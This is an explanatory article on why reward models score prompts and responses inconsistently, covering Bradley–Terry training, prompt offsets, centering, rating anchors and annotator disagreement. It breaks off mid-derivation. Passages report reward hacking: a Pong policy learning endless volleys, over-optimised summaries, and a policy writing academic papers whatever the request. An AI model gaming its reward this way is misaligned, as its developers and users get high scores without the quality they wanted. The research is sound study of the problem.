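# Why reward models struggle to score arbitrary prompts and responses consistently

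## What a reward model is and what its score is used for

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score for quality. Developers train it on judgements that people, or other AI systems, have made about earlier responses. They then use the score to train language and image models, choose among several answers, or filter data when asking a person each time would cost too much. The prompt may be a question, a request for a poem or a description of a picture, and one model often has to score responses to all of these. The same score often means different things for different prompts, so a poem and a piece of code can both score 2.0 without being equally good.

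Reward models come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips. It taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 such choices, made in under an hour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

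### Why people compare responses instead of grading them

When people grade responses from 1 to 5, they use the scale differently, and one person's standard may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Comparisons also made the model easier to fit in some of their experiments. On simulated robots, where the size of the true reward varied a great deal, a model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from the reward totals. On Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage.

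Another reason, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, is that judging is far easier than writing. For example, someone who could not write a good poem can often pick the better of two poems.

This work produces preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the judge preferred. Collection methods vary. In the 2017 experiments, people watched two clips of one or two seconds each and answered in three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs that people could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Other interfaces ask how much better one response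 is, on a scale that sometimes allows a tie. According to Lambert, nearly everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label.

### From pairs to a score

A language model's last layer normally gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. This number is usually computed from the model's internal representation of the final token, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). By that point the model has processed the whole prompt and response.

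Preference pairs contain no scores, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response $A$ to response $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

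Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of response $A$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose $A$ scores 2.0 and $B$ scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the chance that a person prefers $A$ is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

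Training adjusts the model until the labels that people gave become as probable as possible. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss, or penalty, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. In the worked case the loss is 0.20 if the labeller did choose $A$ and 1.70 if the labeller chose $B$. The push on the gap between the two scores equals the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Confident mistakes move the model a lot, and pairs that it already predicts well hardly move it.

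Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would fit this pair equally well. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all of the model's scores by the same amount so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with human-written answers.

The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 82% to about 79%.

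Some developers train reward models on ratings instead of preferences, using regression to predict the rating itself. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found no good evidence that either approach was better when the data matched. So they collected preferences for a dataset that already had ratings, compared the two approaches on it, and then combined them.

### Language-model judges

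Instead of training a reward model, a developer can prompt a general language model, often with no further training, to score a response or compare two. This is called a language-model judge, and it may write out its reasoning first. The term "learned judge" covers both reward models and language-model judges.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish several ways to prompt a language model to judge responses. The model can be given one response and score it with a digit, or be given two and either score each with a digit or name the better one. Wang and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the results, because such judges show position bias, favouring a response for where it appears.

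The digit a judge writes as its score leaves out some information. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each possible token, including each digit. Suppose 7 is the most likely digit for two responses, at 50% each. The judge puts 30% on 8 and 20% on 6 for the first response, and 10% on 8 and 40% on 6 for the second. A developer who reads only the most likely digit gives both responses a 7, but the average over digits, weighted by probability, is 7.1 for the first and 6.7 for the second.

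Wang and colleagues compared the weighted average with the most likely digit or verdict on four judges from 2023 and 2024, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored one response at a time on a nine-point scale, using the most likely digit produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average agreed with the human label about 70% of the time, so it recovered real information about which response was better. Having the judges write out their reasoning tended to concentrate the probability on one digit, which usually made the average less accurate when they were scoring responses. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses the weighted average as the judge's score.

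A similar calculation works for a yes-or-no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking whether reasoning is correct, adds up the probability of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides it by the total probability for "yes" and "no". If the judge puts 60% on "yes" and 20% on "no", the score is 0.75. The verdict alone would be "yes" for both a response scoring 0.51 and one scoring 0.99.

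### What developers do with the score

The simplest use is best-of-n. A model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, classes this as a way of using more computation when the model answers, since the model that writes the responses does not change. Best-of-n needs only the within-prompt ranking, the order of responses to the same prompt. A prompt offset, which is an amount added equally to all the scores for one prompt, therefore does not change which response the developer keeps.

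In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy writes responses, receives their scores, and shifts towards the kinds of response that score above a baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the baseline is the average score of several responses to the same prompt, so any offset added to the scores of all responses to that prompt cancels. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, commonly uses a second learned model to predict the expected score, so the offset cancels only to the extent that the prediction includes it.

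The size of the gaps between scores can matter too. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on the score minus a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the same constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change the best policy. Doubling the gaps between scores on one prompt makes the best policy move farther from $\pi_0$ on that prompt than on others. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs score gaps of comparable size across prompts, but not a common level.

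Pooled selection means keeping the highest-scoring responses from a collection that spans many prompts, for instance to build a training set, so it requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Suppose that two programs written for one prompt score 3.1 and 2.8, and two poems written for another score 0.4 and −1.2. Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt selects one program and one poem, but keeping the top two of all four selects both programs, even if the higher-scoring poem is excellent and the second program is mediocre. Both procedures are called rejection sampling, which makes the pooled version's extra requirement easy to overlook.

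A fixed cut-off requires even more consistent scores, because the same number has to mean the same quality for every prompt. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained only on samples that scored at least 0.5 on an automatic measure called QwenVQAScore, which left 204,181 of 357,300 samples, or 57%. If such a measure scored all images for one kind of prompt 0.1 too low, good images for those prompts would be dropped while worse images for other prompts were kept. In the paper's comparison, weighting the samples by their reward worked better than the cut-off on every benchmark.

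### Measuring a judge, and two ways it can fail

Reward models are usually tested on preference pairs kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred, and random guessing would get 50%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on the preferences of labellers whose judgements were in the training data, and 69.6% on those of other labellers. Accuracy depends only on the order of two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can do well even if its scores include large offsets that vary by prompt.

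A judge is calibrated when its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1.5 implies an 82% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. If they prefer it in only 65% of such pairs, the judge is overconfident. Wang and colleagues measure calibration with the squared error between the judge's confidence and the human label, which is lowest on average when the confidence equals the true frequency.

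Raw agreement between two judges can mislead, because some of it would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, as it is for two options that everyone picks equally often, kappa is about 0.45. The correction matters more when one verdict dominates. Two judges who each pass 95% of responses at random will agree more than 90% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

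Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts and responses a judge was trained on and those it later scores. It does not always make scores unreliable. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was trained only on Reddit posts, yet on summaries of news articles it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Reinforcement learning also creates a shift. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the changing policy writes text ever farther from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

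Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Christiano and colleagues saw it in the video game Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. Stiennon and colleagues produced the same failure in text summaries by weakening the penalty in steps. The summaries improved at first, but with more optimisation the labellers liked them less while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

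## The view that the training objective leaves the score's level undetermined

One explanation for inconsistent scores is that the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the level of a prompt's scores, meaning how high they typically are. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so even perfectly consistent preferences would leave the level undetermined.

### Why the loss does not fix the level

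Take any reward model $r$ and add to each score an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For two responses to the same prompt, the gap is then

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, and the offset cancels from that gap for every pair and every choice of $c$. So $r$ and $r'$ have exactly the same loss on any set of preference pairs. They also have the same pair accuracy, and best-of-n picks the same response with either. Collecting more of these pairs does not help choose between them. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would help, but standard preference datasets do not contain those.

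However, the level of a real reward model's scores is not random, because a single network scores all prompts. Its starting weights and the features it learns on some prompts influence the level on others. Still, two models with the same loss can have very different levels. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) mention in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a problem for developers who combine several reward models and compute statistics over their scores. Those statistics mean little, because models with different offsets give different scores even when they rank all the responses identically.

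### An example with two prompts

In the table below, one prompt asks for a summary of an email and the other for a haiku. Each has two responses, which people have rated from 0 to 4. Model 2 gives the same scores as model 1, except that it adds 4 to both haiku. Model 3 subtracts 2 from both.

| Response | Human rating | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
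| Summary B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Haiku A | 3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Haiku B | 1 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| **Top half of the pool** | | Summary A, Haiku A | Haiku A, Haiku B | Summary A, Summary B |
| **Mean rating of the top half** | | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In all three models, the gap is 1.5 for the summaries and 2.0 for the haiku, so the losses are 0.20 and 0.13 and the pair accuracy is 100%. But a developer who keeps the top half of the pool gets a different training set from each model, and with model 2 keeps the worst haiku and drops the best summary. A fixed cut-off at 0.8 would keep two responses with model 1, three with model 2 and one with model 3.

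Offsets can also distort comparisons between policies that answer different prompts, because the policy whose prompts have higher offsets gets an advantage. If both policies answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them, their average scores contain the same offsets and the comparison is fair.

### How much real scores vary between prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how much this matters in practice. It pools responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and calculates their average human rating. It reports the accuracy of within-prompt rankings separately.

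They also measured the between-prompt variance share, the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. The share is 0 if prompts do not differ in their average score and 1 if scores differ only between prompts. On the validation part of HelpSteer2, which has two responses to each of 519 prompts, six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had shares between 0.34 and 0.64. The share for the human ratings was −0.01, which is zero within the margin of error. People's average ratings were about the same across prompts, but the models' average scores differed a lot.

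Prompt length accounts for a little of this. All 17 released models they tested scored responses to the longer half of the single-turn prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the two halves.

The human share was above zero on the older HelpSteer dataset, in which one person rated each response. It was 0.26 there, compared with 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 learned judges. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in their responses, raters and rating procedures, and the researchers could not determine which of these differences explained the change in the human share. The learned judges had a higher share than the human raters on both datasets.

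The derivation explains why training on pairs does not remove offsets, but the Bradley–Terry loss cannot be the only reason for such high shares. Three of the six reward models were trained on preference pairs, and their shares on HelpSteer2 were 0.45 to 0.64. The other three were trained on ratings, with a loss that does penalise a wrong level, but their shares were still 0.34 to 0.57. Two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.46 and 0.50 when they simply wrote a rating.

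### Training with and without the level

To test whether information about the level improves selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that differed only in that respect. They used a regression loss, which splits into two parts. For a prompt with $n$ responses, let $e_j = r_j - h_j$ be the difference between the score and the human rating of response $j$, and let a bar mark an average over the $n$ responses. Then

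$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

The first term on the right measures errors in the score differences between responses to the same prompt, so an offset does not change it. The second term compares the prompt's mean score with its mean rating, so it penalises an offset.

One version of the training used both terms with the correct mean ratings. Another shuffled the mean ratings, so that each prompt got another prompt's mean. A third left out the second term. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, five times per version, and tested the models on 1,123 other prompts.

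| Model and training | Pair accuracy within prompts | Mean rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct means | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B, shuffled means | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7B, no mean term | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B, correct means | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B, shuffled means | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B, no mean term | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version without the mean term was the most accurate within prompts, but it selected worse responses than the version with correct means. At 1.7 billion parameters the difference was 0.118 points on the 0-to-4 scale, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160, and it had the same sign in all five runs. Random selection would give 2.850 and selection by the human ratings themselves 3.808. Compared with random selection, then, training on the correct means gave about a third more improvement than training without them. A developer who chose between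 these models by pair accuracy would choose the wrong one for filtering data. (The opposite also happens: a judge can agree well with people overall but rank the responses to each prompt poorly.)

The regression without a mean term is not Bradley–Terry training, so the researchers also compared against a Bradley–Terry model more directly. They trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested on HelpSteer's validation prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct means selected responses that people rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model's selections. When the models picked the best of four responses to one prompt, the difference was only 0.016 points, and the interval included zero. This fits the view that the Bradley–Terry model's main weakness was in comparing across prompts. But the two models ordered 21% of pairs within prompts differently, so the level may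 not explain the whole 0.180-point difference.

Another calculation supports the same conclusion. If someone who knew all the human ratings chose how many responses to keep from each prompt, but had to take them in the reward model's order, the mean rating of the selected responses would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points for the six released models. Letting that person also reorder the responses within prompts would add only another 0.035 to 0.055 points. These are upper limits, since nobody knows the ratings in advance and a single person's rating is noisy. Even so, most of the possible improvement came from choosing better between prompts. Ties contribute to this, because prompts whose responses are all equally good do not affect pair accuracy but do affect which responses belong in a pool.

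### Why subtracting the average made selection worse

If the problem is an unwanted offset for each prompt, one can estimate the offset and subtract it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two small language models to generate twelve extra responses to each prompt, scored them, and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original responses. This method, called centering, leaves the order of responses within each prompt unchanged.

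Centering lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six reward models on HelpSteer, by amounts ranging from 0.066 points for DPA to 0.333 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Before centering, the models selected responses with mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centering therefore removed about three-quarters of the Skywork model's advantage over random selection.

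Centering subtracts each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, which removes real differences in quality between responses to different prompts. Suppose people rate four answers to an easy question 4, 4, 4 and 3, and four answers to a hard programming task 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a perfect reward model gives exactly these scores. The averages are 3.75 and 1, so the centered scores are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75 for the question, and 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the task. The program rated 2 now has the highest score of all eight responses, above three answers rated 4. A centered score measures how much better a response is than other responses to the same prompt, not how good it is overall.

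The same thing happened with real scores. Centering replaced half of the responses that the Skywork model had selected. People had rated the removed responses 3.31 on average and their replacements 2.65. That difference of 0.66 points across half the set lowers the overall average by 0.33, which is the whole loss. Across the six models, centering took 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated responses.

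The level of a reward model's scores contains useful information, even when the model learned only from pairs. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. These correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, which suggests that the useful information depends on reading the response together with its prompt. The level is probably informative because features that separate good from bad responses within a prompt, such as whether the response answers the question at all, also differ between prompts. A network that learns these features gets some information about the differences between prompts, even though the loss does not require it.

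Prompts' average scores are hard to correct because they mix real differences in quality with an artefact. The researchers tried subtracting only a fraction of each prompt's average, using separate prompts to choose the fraction. In almost every case the best fraction was zero, meaning no subtraction at all. They also fitted separate weights to the average and to each response's distance from it, which changed the result by between −0.011 and +0.018 points relative to the raw scores. The argument against subtracting the full average would be much weaker if all prompts had responses of equal average quality, as human ratings suggest is the case for the HelpSteer2 dataset.

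Centering also worsened selection for both Claude judges, and for all six reward models on IFEval, a test of whether responses follow checkable instructions. On summaries of news articles, it clearly worsened selection for four of the six.

It is less certain that better selection leads to better trained models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered with raw and with centered scores, two language-model judges found no difference between the policies. This test was weak, because the judges gave the same verdict on at most 27% of the prompts when the order of the responses was swapped.

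### Ratings and user satisfaction as anchors

A more direct fix is to train on labels with their own level, such as ratings. The loss for a response with score $r$ and rating $h$ is then $(r - h)^2$. Adding an offset $c$ to the score changes the loss to $(r + c - h)^2$, so the offset no longer cancels, and training pulls the scores towards the ratings.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same responses, and found that models trained on either were about equally accurate. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, their best rating-trained model scored 93.0% and their best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch on pairs scored 92.7%. The rating-trained model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their strongest pair-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response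 that scored −15 was as likely to be one people had preferred as one they had rejected. They therefore recommend rating-trained models for filtering by a fixed cut-off, and pair-trained models only for comparing responses to the same prompt.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues first trained that pair-trained model on ratings from 0 to 4. They then trained it on pairs and extrapolated the change in its weights, which raised its accuracy to 94.1%, but its final scores no longer followed the 0-to-4 scale. Adding pairs is useful because ratings miss small differences. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating.

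Rating-trained models do not always keep a stable scale on new data either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each model that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same cut-offs kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, and the increase was largest for the three rating-trained models, at 54% to 60% kept. Some of the increase may be correct, since HelpSteer2 could contain better responses. But for the rating-trained DPA model, the share of kept responses that people had rated below 2 rose from under 2% to about 8%. For four of the six models, this share stayed within five percentage points of its original value.

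User reactions also provide labels with a level. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on conversations between people and chatbots, using each user's next message as evidence of satisfaction. A language model sorted these messages into categories, and the researchers removed the unclear ones. This left 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (the user rejected the response) to 4 (the user was explicitly satisfied). For each response, the reward model predicts the chance that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these chances. If they are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6, whatever the prompt.

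Peng and colleagues then tested the scores across prompts, on 948 conversations kept out of training. They measured how often a response with positive feedback outscored one with negative feedback when the two could come from any prompts. Their model did this significantly better than reward models trained on pairs. But the test favored their model, because the test labels came from the same collection of conversations and nearly the same sorting procedure as the model's training data. On HelpSteer, where people outside that procedure supplied the ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the larger WildReward model selected responses with a mean rating of 3.24, which is within the range of the six other reward models.

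Satisfaction labels can also introduce offsets. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so good responses to a whole class of prompts get low labels. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels. Training the smaller model without the correction lowered its accuracy on pairs where refusing was the right choice from 90.4% to 28.5%.

### When an offset attaches to a format

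So far the offset has depended only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect how responses to that prompt are ranked. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that real reward models learn offsets that also depend on the response. Suppose that in the training data, every request for an academic paper is answered with academic papers, and every request for a short brief with briefs. A model can then attach a high offset to the paper format instead of the request. The training loss is the same either way, because both responses in every pair have the same format.

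The difference appears during reinforcement learning. If the policy answers a request for a brief with an academic paper, the response may get the high offset of academic papers and outscore a proper brief. The policy then learns to write papers whatever the user asks for. In an example from Wang, Shi and colleagues, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a piece in the style of a technology article higher (−3.01) than an actual advertisement (−3.15), so an offset that training left undetermined caused a ranking error within a single prompt.

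Their remedy adds a second output $C(x)$ to the reward model. The network computes it at the last token of the prompt, before it has read any of the response. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss,

$$\big(r(x,y_w) - C(x)\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y_l) - C(x)\big)^2$$

multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. This teaches $C(x)$ to predict the average score for the prompt, and policy training then uses $r(x,y) - C(x)$. With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the technology article −5.76, which is the right order.

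Subtracting $C(x)$ cannot by itself have corrected the order of the responses, because $C(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The improvement must come from training with the penalty, which discourages scores far from what the prompt alone predicts. Adding the same amount to $r$ and $C$ does not change the penalty, so the penalty does not determine the level either. The method then subtracts the level from the score, so the result resembles centering and suits policy training better than selection from a pool.

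### What policy training needs

The undetermined level is not a problem for the many uses of reward models that never compare scores across prompts, such as best-of-n and GRPO. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a close relative of GRPO when they trained a policy with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. They sampled four responses per prompt and compared each score with the average of the other three. The resulting policy scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while one trained with PPO scored 58.6. They suspect that PPO's learned baseline made it less stable. Offsets could be part of the reason, because the baseline has to predict them, but REINFORCE also had four times as many responses per training step.

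Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result that shows why offsets also drop out under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy that best balances score and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

As before, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so this factor cancels.

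The size of the gaps between scores does affect the best policy. Multiplying all scores by a constant $k$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$, because both turn $r/\beta$ into $kr/\beta$. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, and their scores differ by 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses the higher-scoring response 82% of the time. Doubling the scores or halving $\beta$ raises this to 95%. As Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies.

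A developer can increase $\beta$ to correct for a reward model whose gaps are too large everywhere. But one value of $\beta$ normally applies to all prompts, so this does not help when the gaps are too large on some prompts and too small on others. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, which removes these differences in scale. However, it then treats scores of 1.00 and 1.02 just like scores of 1 and 3, even if the small difference is noise.

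Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, addressed level and scale together. They argue that scores that are poorly calibrated across prompts can make policy training unstable. Their reward is the probability that a response beats a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Any offset shared by the two responses cancels, and the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 3 points above the reference answer gets a reward of 95%, and one that scores 6 points above it gets 99.8%, so the policy gains little from raising the score of a response that already wins easily. Xu and colleagues report better results than standard PPO on internal and public tests, but their full method also uses a different kind of reward model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from calibration. The reward also still depends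 on the quality of the reference answer, since the same response gets a higher reward when the reference answer is worse.

Unlike the level, the gaps between scores affect the Bradley–Terry loss, but they measure how widely people agree on which response is better. If 95% of people prefer one response to another, the best-fitting gap is about 2.9. If 60% do, it is about 0.4. A formatting slip that nearly everyone dislikes would therefore produce a gap about seven times as large as a dangerous error in a medical dose that most people overlook.

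## The view that human preferences do not contain one consistent score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one score and that people's choices depend on these scores. Some researchers argue that for many prompts no such score exists, because annotators want different things or because several answers are equally good. On those prompts, even a perfect training method would have no consistent score to learn.

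### How often annotators disagree

Preference datasets usually give one combined label per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual annotators' labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. The paper calls a pair divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

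Mistakes explain only some of the disagreement. The researchers sorted a sample of divergent pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, while errors in a response, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. For example, given a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, people can reasonably prefer either the 356-word response or the 53-word one. The percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6).

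Developers often take a majority vote before training, which removes the disagreement from the data. Suppose three of four annotators prefer response $A$. If training uses all four labels, the loss is lowest when $A$ scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than the other response, which implies a 75% chance of preferring $A$. After a majority vote, only one label favoring $A$ remains, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

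Zhang and colleagues found that reward models separate two responses almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite responses. On MultiPref, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, a released 27-billion-parameter model, gave its favoured response an 84% chance of winning on agreed pairs and a 76% chance on pairs that most annotators called ties. Training on every annotator's label lowered a smaller Bradley–Terry model's confidence from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. It did not make the model better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

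### Pooling people who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input. It can be the annotator's identity, for example, or the instructions that the annotator followed. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For $n$ responses, it ranks them by the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative:

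$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses $A$, $B$, $C$ from best to worst, and 40% rank them $B$, $C$, $A$.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average |
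|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put $B$ about 0.3 above $A$, which implies that 58% of people prefer $B$ to $A$, but only 40% do. If annotators had never seen $C$, their labels would have put $A$ first. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses annotators compared, even though nobody's opinion of the two has changed.

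Pooled labels also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units, the average gain is 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. More comparisons would not help, because the researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone when context, such as a user's income, is hidden.

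The researchers then tested a real case of hidden context, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had labelled half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both halves was not given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness labels 52.4%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than chance, with an accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. The combined model's single score had to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and the developers had never chosen how much weight each should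 get.

### When preferences form a cycle

A group's preferences can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst. One ranks them $A$, $B$, $C$, another $B$, $C$, $A$, and the third $C$, $A$, $B$. Two of the three prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. To predict a two-to-one split, the Bradley–Terry model needs a gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, in each comparison. But the three gaps must add up to zero:

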